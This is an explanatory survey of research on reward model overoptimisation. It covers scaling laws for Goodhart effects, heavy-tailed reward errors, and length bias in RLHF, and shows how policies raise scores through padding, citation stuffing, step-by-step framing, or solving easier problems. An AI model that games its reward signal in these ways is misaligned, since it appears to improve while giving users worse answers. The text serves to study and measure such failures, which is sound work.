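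Larger reward models did better, and both best-of-$n$ coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure across methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only kept the policy from moving further, as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training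 settings.

The logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula is less certain than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The formula also fits these methods well, but a quadratic in $d$ has a similar error.

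### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues' reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but they found no simple formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

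$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of a set of answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. A limit of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. But the policy can only pick out good answers that appear in the comparisons, and the best of $N$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above average. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would therefore raise this second bound by about 12%.

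The formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. This is surprising because, under the theory's assumptions, a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a real reward model generalises from features that answers share. If the formula holds more widely, developers should let the KL limit grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

### What a gold model cannot show

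In the riddle, the gold model gives the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so the experiment treats the pothole as the better answer and credits the small model with finding it. But the gold model is also a network trained on people's choices, so it has errors too, and the experiment counts any error that both models share as an improvement. If both overrate long answers, a policy can raise both scores by padding its answers, and the curve will not turn down where a human reader's opinion of the answers would.

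Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) therefore describe the overoptimisation they measured as a lower bound in the conference version of their paper. They expect the underestimate to get worse as the small model approaches the gold model's size.

In an online discussion of the work, Gao (posting as leogao) distinguishes three problems. A reward model may be wrong about answers unlike its training data, it may fail to capture the training data itself, and that data may not reflect what people want. The gold-model experiments cover the first two. Gao thinks the third plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

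### Why the curves turn down

Random error in the score can't explain the downturn by itself. Suppose the small model's score $r$ is the gold score $R$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The gold score then keeps rising, like the true reward in the previous section's normal examples, but by only a fraction of the rise in $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid r] = \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(Z)}\; r$$

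If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained is real.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. In terms of the covariance identity, the gold score falls once the policy's current answers tend to have lower gold scores the higher the reward model scores them.

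Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers should then delay the downturn. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$ if the coefficients stay the same across rounds and the distances from each round add up. The loss to random error would remain. They did not test this prediction.

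Rare, extreme scores could also cause a failure, and a KL penalty may not prevent it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study scores with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above $s$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-as}$ for every positive $a$. Their proof raises the total probability of answers scoring above $s$ to $c/s$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, and the KL divergence is at most about

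$$\frac{c}{s} \log \frac{1}{P(\text{score} > s)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $s$, so the KL divergence needed goes to zero as $s$ increases. Suppose one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. If a policy raises that rate to one in a thousand, its average score rises by at least a point, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. For a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain needs a KL divergence of at least 0.5. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy can have a very high average score and almost no KL divergence, with no improvement in true reward. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy.

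Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward rise without bound if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

They then tested two public reward models for heavy tails. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts that Starling would overrate and found none worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points.

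Heavy tails are therefore probably not the reason for Gao and colleagues' downturn. Kwa and colleagues can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had them, but they prefer the explanation that the error depends on the true reward. In their example, the reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly and makes large random errors only on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers, so selecting for high scores stops improving quality.

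### An accurate score can teach slowly

Developers also care about how fast a policy improves, because they usually stop training after a few passes through the prompts. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that an accurate reward model does not guarantee fast improvement, because accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the policy's likely answers all score nearly the same, training only weakly favours any of them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the variance of the score among the initial policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts.

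They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. One of the scores they trained on ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did, but they had compressed its values to a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630, after adjustment to a common scale. The perfectly accurate score raised the true reward much more slowly than these less accurate models did. Early in training, an ordinary reward model raised it more than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the ordinary models and sometimes fell.

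After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other language models. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the one squeezed on purpose, so they don't show that accuracy generally hurts. The squeezed score, though poor for training, would have been ideal for best-of-$n$, which uses only the ranking.

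Variance also depends on the policy. If two answers to a prompt are equally good, one reward model may give a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that sometimes gives the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes gives the second answer but almost never the first. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for that rise to give the best true reward.

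### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which wrong scores matter in training. It analyses a simplified policy in which changing the probability of one answer has no side effects on similar answers. Training then pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score.

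In their main example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all others −1. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% of the time, and otherwise one of many poor answers. The average reward is then −0.44. The push on the best answer is $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$, and on the mediocre one it is $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.37$, about 26 times as strong. At first the best answer becomes even rarer, and training can get stuck on the mediocre one for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, and the policy moves directly towards it.

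The exponential policy from the previous section would not get stuck, because its ratio of best to mediocre answers rises steadily with optimisation pressure. Gradient training gets stuck because of the path it takes.

Shang and colleagues also describe errors that have almost no effect. A wrong score below the policy's initial average usually does no harm, unless the answer was one of the best, because training makes answers with below-average scores less likely. A wrong score also matters little if the policy almost never gives the answer, but this is guaranteed only for a limited amount of training, and longer training requires a lower initial probability. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the earlier example, in which strong optimisation turned a one-in-10,000 mistake into a common one.

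Other errors can slow learning without any reward hacking. If the policy often gives a poor answer and the reward model gives it a mediocre score, training can stall on that answer even though better answers score higher.

These results suggest a fairer accuracy test that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train each of four policies. Their measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

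### Can a benchmark predict overoptimisation?

In mathematics, researchers can check final answers against known solutions, so they don't need a gold model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use this to compare 14 public reward models. For each one they ran best-of-$n$ up to $n = 1{,}024$ and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the proportion of correct answers, $f$, and to the reward model's score, $g$. They define the degree of overoptimisation as the area between the two curves relative to the area under $f$:

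$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f - g|}{\int f}$$

$\gamma$ measures any gap between the curves. If accuracy rises steadily but the score rises faster, $\gamma$ is positive even though nothing has gone wrong for users.

Measuring $\gamma$ took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict it with less computation. One of the 16 designs they tried followed a popular benchmark and paired correct human-written solutions with incorrect ones written by GPT-4. Its results explained only 3% of the variation in $\gamma$ for one of their two policies. The human solutions were much shorter than machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell many pairs apart by length. The best design explained 94%. It compared three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of language models, and a reward model passed only if every correct solution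 outscored every incorrect one.

A design that predicted $\gamma$ well was not always the best at predicting how well policies performed after reinforcement learning. One design explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ and 74% of the variation in performance, while another explained more than 83% of the latter.

Newer kinds of reward model have a similar problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies language models that read two stories and state which is better, instead of giving each a number. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, served as the true reward. On a fixed set of human-written stories, smaller judges that wrote out their reasoning first agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that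 answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained against the immediate judge peaked at 961 and the one trained against the reasoning judge at 803, on a scale like chess ratings. The second policy later fell to 501. Written reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods. A smaller follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

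### A legal reward built by hand

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. Their reward is a fixed formula, not a learned model:

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

Here $\tilde{c}$, $\tilde{l}$ and $\tilde{w}$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words, each measured in standard deviations from the initial policy's average and capped at three. Correctness has no weight. The experiment shows what happens when a policy optimises these features, but it can't show that a reward model trained on lawyers' preferences would learn them.

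During training the reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed near zero. At first the policy answered 90% of the 320 test questions, getting 50% of the total right and 40% wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 11%, getting about 7% right and 4% wrong, for an average of about 0.03. Correct answers fell mainly because the policy stopped answering most questions, and the average true reward changed little because wrong answers fell too.

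Length seems to have caused much of the damage, although it added little to the reward directly. The average answer grew by 86 words, which adds roughly 0.4 points under the formula, less than a fifth of the total rise. Most of the rest must have come from citations and legal terms. But the instructions told the model to put its yes or no at the end, and generation stopped at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). By the end of training, answers were using all 256 tokens, so many may have been cut off before reaching the yes or no.

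Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how much of the collapse comes from this cut-off and how much from a learned habit of not answering. They ran the experiment only once and suggest testing the trained model again with a higher limit.

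## Length in early chatbot training: how much of a rising score was longer answers

Sahoo and Shenk knew which features could raise their reward because they had written the formula. With a learned reward model, researchers have to infer these features from the language model's answers. In the early 2020s, length was the obvious candidate. Several research groups noticed that their language models gave longer answers after RLHF, but most treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in score came with longer answers. Their language models are small and old by today's standards, but the method works for any measurable feature.

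### Three datasets and one small language model

The experiments use three public datasets, all meant to teach helpfulness.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers to general questions | Human annotators | 19,600 | 169 |
| Stack | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Upvotes on the site | 100,000 | 236 |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | A language model wrote one answer to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful | 40,000 | 45 |

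For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B. They then optimised a policy of the same size with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for chatbots at the time. A KL penalty discouraged the policy from moving away from its reference policy, a version of LLaMA-7B that could already follow instructions.

On 500 new prompts per dataset, the average answer grew from 100 tokens under the reference policy to 230 under the optimised policy on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators from the *AlpacaFarm* framework (2023), built from OpenAI's language models, replaced human judges. The panel preferred the optimised policy's answer 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack, and 63% on RLCD.

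### Comparing answers of the same length

If optimisation only makes answers longer, answers of any given length should score the same before and after. The average score would rise only because more answers fall into the high-scoring lengths. To check this, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the two policies within each bucket. They call the weighted average of these differences the non-length reward gain (NRG):

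$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b + n'_b}{N}\,\big(\bar r'_b - \bar r_b\big)$$

Here $n_b$ and $\bar r_b$ are the number and average score of the reference policy's answers in bucket $b$, $n'_b$ and $\bar r'_b$ are the same for the optimised policy, and $N$ is the total number of answers.

A made-up example with 100 answers from each policy shows the calculation:

| Length (tokens) | Reference answers | Their average score | Optimised answers | Their average score | Difference |
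|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100–119 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 120–139 | 10 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The overall average rises from 0.25 to 0.91, a gain of 0.66. The three buckets hold 70, 60 and 70 of the 200 answers, so the non-length reward gain (NRG) is $0.35 \times 0.1 + 0.30 \times 0.1 + 0.35 \times 0.2 = 0.135$. This is about 20% of the total gain, and the other 80% comes from answers moving into longer buckets.

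The real results differed widely between datasets:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Same share with a KL penalty three times as strong | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks because few length buckets contained answers from both policies. Answers averaged 100 tokens under the reference policy and 230 under the optimised one, and a bucket with answers from only one policy has no difference to measure. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran the version with the stronger penalty, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. Its figure of 15.1% is more reliable, although the score rose by only 0.20.

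Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack's share was higher probably because the policy had little room to gain through length, since its reference policy already gave answers of 203 tokens and generation stopped at 256. They add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length. With a higher limit, the same reward model might have produced a much lower share.

### A reward that measures only length

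Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything about an answer except its length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest at a target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The comparison method was to sample eight answers from the reference policy and keep the longest. The table gives the average length and the panel's win rate against ordinary reference answers.

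| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Longest of eight reference answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

A developer could not have told from win rates alone whether the reward model had learned anything beyond length. Direct comparisons were slightly more informative. In the first version of the paper, answers from models trained on length alone beat those from standard PPO 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, and 43% on Stack. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about two percentage points, so only the Stack result clearly favours the learned reward model.

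The panel's preference for long answers can't fully explain these win rates. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-only policy's answer but won less often. This is puzzling because a length-only score gives PPO no reason to choose one 118-token answer over another. Under the exponential policy described earlier, answers of a given length would have the same mix of content as before PPO. Either the spread of lengths mattered, or PPO also changed the content. Singhal and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to lengthen its answers by describing more. Without the penalty, win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD even though the answers were longer, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

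### Where the preference for length came from

The datasets favour longer answers only mildly. Always picking the longer answer matches 55.7% of the preferences in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models' scores depended much more heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

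To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from most pairs. When the gap was large, the reward model had usually scored the longer answer higher, both when it agreed with the annotators and when it didn't. The reward models seem to have learned to favour length from a fairly small set of easy pairs, then applied this to pairs where annotators preferred the shorter answer.

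A reward model for harmlessness, by contrast, tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), probably because a short refusal is often harmless. PPO against this model did not lengthen answers, so PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward model.

### Attempts to remove the effect, and what they cost

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the reward model's training data. They discarded pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. They kept only the roughly half of pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. They added pairs whose rejected answer came from a different prompt, so that relevance mattered more than style. The table shows accuracy on held-out preferences, then the correlation between length and score.

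| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| With mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. It worked well on Stack, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the reference policy's, and the panel preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation barely fell, although length alone no longer predicted which answer was preferred. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is hard to remove, but longer RLCD answers may instead contain more of the qualities preferred in the data.

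Adding mismatched pairs was the only change that did not reduce accuracy. With it, the win rate over standard PPO was 58% on Stack, about even on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

Changes to PPO itself were less successful. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, skipped updates on long answers, subtracted a penalty for length, and rescaled the scores with a running average. The length penalty stopped the score from improving on WebGPT and Stack, and skipping long answers did the same on Stack and RLCD. The other runs still produced longer answers than the reference policy. They scored lower than standard PPO and had win rates of 41% to 49% against it.

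In the run with rescaled scores, WebGPT answers averaged 128 tokens, compared with 230 for standard PPO. The reward model scored the longer answers 0.30 points higher on average, but the panel showed almost no preference between the two policies, with the shorter answers winning 49% of the time. At least on WebGPT, the extra 100 or so tokens seem to have raised the score without raising judged quality.

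### Is length a legitimate feature?

Comparing answers within length buckets attributes the effect of anything that changes with length to length itself. Suppose a reward model counts relevant facts and ignores length, and each fact takes 20 tokens to state. A policy that learns to include more facts moves its answers into longer buckets, while the average score within each bucket stays the same. The non-length reward gain (NRG) is then zero, and the whole increase in score is attributed to length, even though length doesn't affect the score directly.

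Singhal and colleagues accept that people may have good reasons to prefer longer, more informative answers, and that their length-only experiment doesn't show that the preference judgments were wrong. They are concerned that it was so hard to raise the score with PPO except by making answers longer.

The extra length was useful in some sample answers and useless in others. When asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the reference policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. The optimised policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and went through the other options. But when asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it gave a long list of loosely related reasons and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

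Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested whether an automated judge rewards length for its own sake. They had GPT-4 compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers repeated three times lost more often than they won, as did answers filled with broad, unrelated detail. Answers written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly through the amount of information. Their measure of information also rises with length, however, so comparing detailed and concise answers can't fully separate the effects of information and length. The repeated answers are better evidence, but they only rule out a preference for the crudest kind of padding.

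The judges also tend to prefer longer answers. According to *AlpacaFarm*, people chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%, so the two had a similar preference for length on ordinary answers. Optimisation can produce answers outside the ordinary range. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked one GPT-4 model for concise answers and then for detailed ones, and had another GPT-4 model compare each set with the first model's normal answers. The win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones.

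Dubois and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the language model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length difference to zero narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. It also brought the benchmark's ranking of language models closer to a ranking based on human votes, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests the judge gave length more credit than people do. But the correction, like the buckets, removes credit for any useful information that made an answer longer.

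### Changing length on purpose

A better test would take existing answers, choose at random which to lengthen and which to shorten, and keep everything else the same. Random assignment would remove the correlation between length and the original answer's other qualities. If stretching WebGPT answers from 100 to 230 tokens without adding information raised the score by 0.2, length itself would explain about a quarter of the 0.82-point rise, and most of the rest would come from things that usually accompany length.

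A rewrite never changes only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o also corrects typos when it rewrites a text for another purpose. To measure how length affects a long answer's score, they therefore have GPT-4o shorten the answer, then lengthen the shortened version, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both contain GPT-4o's usual corrections, so their effects on the score largely cancel out.

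In one test, typing errors were added to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also corrected the errors and raised the score to −5.6, so comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly attribute the two-point gain to the first letter. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the first letter had no effect.

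When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions, and someone still has to judge whether the rewrites changed what they were meant to change. The method also doesn't predict how much a policy will lengthen its answers.

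Judging whether the reward model is wrong to favour length requires human judgments of the same rewrites. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected these for 100 pairs in which one version was wordier but was meant to say the same thing. The models they tested chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and often disagreed with the majority of three human judges. These newer models therefore still had some preference for length without added content. Nobody has run this test on Singhal and colleagues' reward models, so the share of their "length" gain that came from length itself is unknown.

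Length bias was still common in 2026, though it no longer always favoured long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a length-related bias in all five reward models they tested. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length during training can also push a policy towards other exploited features.

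## Mathematics reward models that rank solutions without seeing the question

Reber and colleagues rewrote only the answers. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) also changed the prompts. When they deleted the question from the input of reward models for mathematics, the models still picked out good solutions, in some cases nearly as well as before. They conclude that such models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

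### Six changes to the input

All four reward models in the study estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Three of them grade each step, and Xu and colleagues used the last step's grade as the score. Two of these three are Skywork models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the other is an 8-billion-parameter model from the RLHFlow project. The fourth is an RLHFlow outcome reward model, also with 8 billion parameters, that grades whole solutions.

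In three of the changes, Xu and colleagues deleted the question, swapped it for the question of another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In the other three, they deleted the first half of the solution's steps, the second half, or everything in the solution except the final answer.

The smallest Skywork model scored 32 solutions to each question before and after each change. Deleting the question moved the scores least. Swapping it moved them more, and changing the numbers moved them more still, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Among the cuts to the solution, keeping only the final answer had the largest effect. The results appear only as histograms, so there are no averages to compare.

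Rankings followed a similar pattern. Among 4 to 32 solutions to the same question, removing the question changed the order less than swapping it or deleting the first half of the steps did.

The most useful results come from best-of-$n$. The Skywork reward models ranked solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the RLHFlow models ranked solutions written by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four benchmarks.

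| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, $n=16$ | Skywork 7B, $n=16$ | RLHFlow outcome, $n=8$ | RLHFlow process, $n=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps deleted | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps deleted | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
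| Question swapped | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(Two of the published averages for the larger Skywork model, 64.5 and 64.7 in the last two rows, don't match the benchmark results behind them. The table gives the recomputed values.)

With the smaller Skywork model, selection without the question kept 1.7 of the 2.1 points gained. But the Qwen model already solved 95.7% of GSM8K, so selection could add little, and differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. On MATH500, accuracy was slightly higher without the question (86.0% against 85.4%). The Llama model had far more room for improvement, and the outcome reward model added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. This loss, which Xu and colleagues call minor, is more than a quarter of the gain.

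### A solution usually contains its question

Input ablation means deleting part of an input to see whether the output changes. Its weakness is that the remaining input may repeat the deleted information. For example, a solution that begins "nine apples shared among three people is 9 ÷ 3" contains most of the question, so deleting the question removes little information.

A perfect judge of correctness would show the same pattern. Without the question $x$, its best estimate for a solution $y$ is an average over the questions that the solution might be answering:

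$$P(\text{correct} \mid y) = \sum_x P(x \mid y)\, P(\text{correct} \mid x, y)$$

If the solution leaves only one plausible question, the judge's estimate without the question equals its estimate with it. The judge would lose accuracy only on mistakes that don't show in the solution. It can spot the error in "9 ÷ 3 = 4" without the question, but it needs the question to see that a solution dividing apples between two people has left out a third.

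The results with swapped questions also fit this reading. A correct solution to one problem is almost always a wrong answer to another, so a model that judged correctness perfectly would score every candidate near zero and choose among them almost at random. The two RLHFlow models' selections were close to random, with 24.0% and 23.2% correct, compared with 24.8% without selection. Changing the numbers in a question also makes most correct solutions wrong, so the scores should change. Xu and colleagues take both results as evidence that the models check for consistency, but a model that judged correctness would produce them too.

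The smaller Skywork model fits the paper's conclusion better. It kept about half of its gain when given the wrong question, as a score that measured only coherence would. But that half is only one percentage point, and the larger Skywork model kept almost none of its gain.

None of this shows that the models' scores depend on the meaning of the question. The models might use the question only to check that the numbers in the solution also appear in it. Xu and colleagues did not try two better tests. One would change the correct answer while keeping the numbers, for example by asking how many apples two of the three people get in total. The other would delete the question and also remove every restatement of it from the solution.

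A small change in score after an ablation therefore shows that the deleted part contributed little that the rest of the input didn't supply, but the reward model may still use that part when it is present. Large changes can also mislead, because deleting the second half of a solution usually removes its final answer, which would make it harder for any judge to assess, and a final answer alone is unlike the worked solutions these models were trained on.

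Tests on general-purpose reward models show that their scores depend strongly on the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) paired answers with random wrong prompts, which lowered the scores from five public models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. For 88% to 99% of answers, the score was higher with the right prompt than with any of four wrong ones. However, recognising an unrelated prompt is much easier than finding a mistake in a relevant solution.

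The mathematics models in Xu and colleagues' study were also weak at finding mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a model can locate the first error in a solution. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists ProcessBench scores of 36.4 and 42.1 for the Skywork models and 26.6 for the RLHFlow process model. Another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5, so the study's results may not carry over to stronger reward models.

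### What a policy could gain from coherence

If a score depended mainly on coherence, a policy could raise it by solving an easier problem than the one the user set. Suppose a policy solves a hard question 5% of the time, misreads it as an easier question and solves that neatly 20% of the time, and otherwise writes something muddled. Muddled answers score 0, correct answers score 1, and solutions to the easier question score 1.2 because easy problems have neater solutions.

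Under the exponential policy described earlier, accuracy rises from 5% to a peak of about 11% near $t = 2.5$, because correct solutions replace muddled ones. It then falls as misreadings replace correct solutions, and drops below 5% near $t = 7.8$. The average score rises throughout. If misreadings and correct solutions scored the same, accuracy would level off at 20%.

Best-of-16 with this made-up score would reduce accuracy to about 2%, since at least one of the 16 answers is nearly always a misreading. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, best-of-16 raised accuracy even when the reward model did not see the question, so high-scoring misreadings can't have been this common among the Qwen model's solutions. Reinforcement learning could still make rare high-scoring misreadings common, but Xu and colleagues did not train a policy.

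*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models that grade the steps of a solution often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. The paper attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones, since even a failed solution usually starts with several correct steps.

In an example from *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. One answer works through numbered steps and arrives at $v = 24$. The other gives only $v = 4$ and a stated confidence of 95%. Both are wrong, but RM-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gives the first a score of 4.8 and the second 2.4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and restating the equation raised it by 0.7. Removing the restatement from the long answer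 lowered its score by 0.5. A policy could therefore learn to restate the question and lay out its steps without getting better at algebra.

### Changing one attribute of an answer

These edits, like the earlier ones that tested length, are counterfactual rewrites. They change one attribute of an answer and aim to keep everything else the same. Unlike ablation, a rewrite gives the reward model a complete, ordinary-looking answer to score.

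The main flaw is that rewriters change other things too, which is why Reber and colleagues rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites. Write $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that gives it the attribute and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ for one that takes it away. For an answer that already has the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$r\big(x,\, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - r\big(x,\, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

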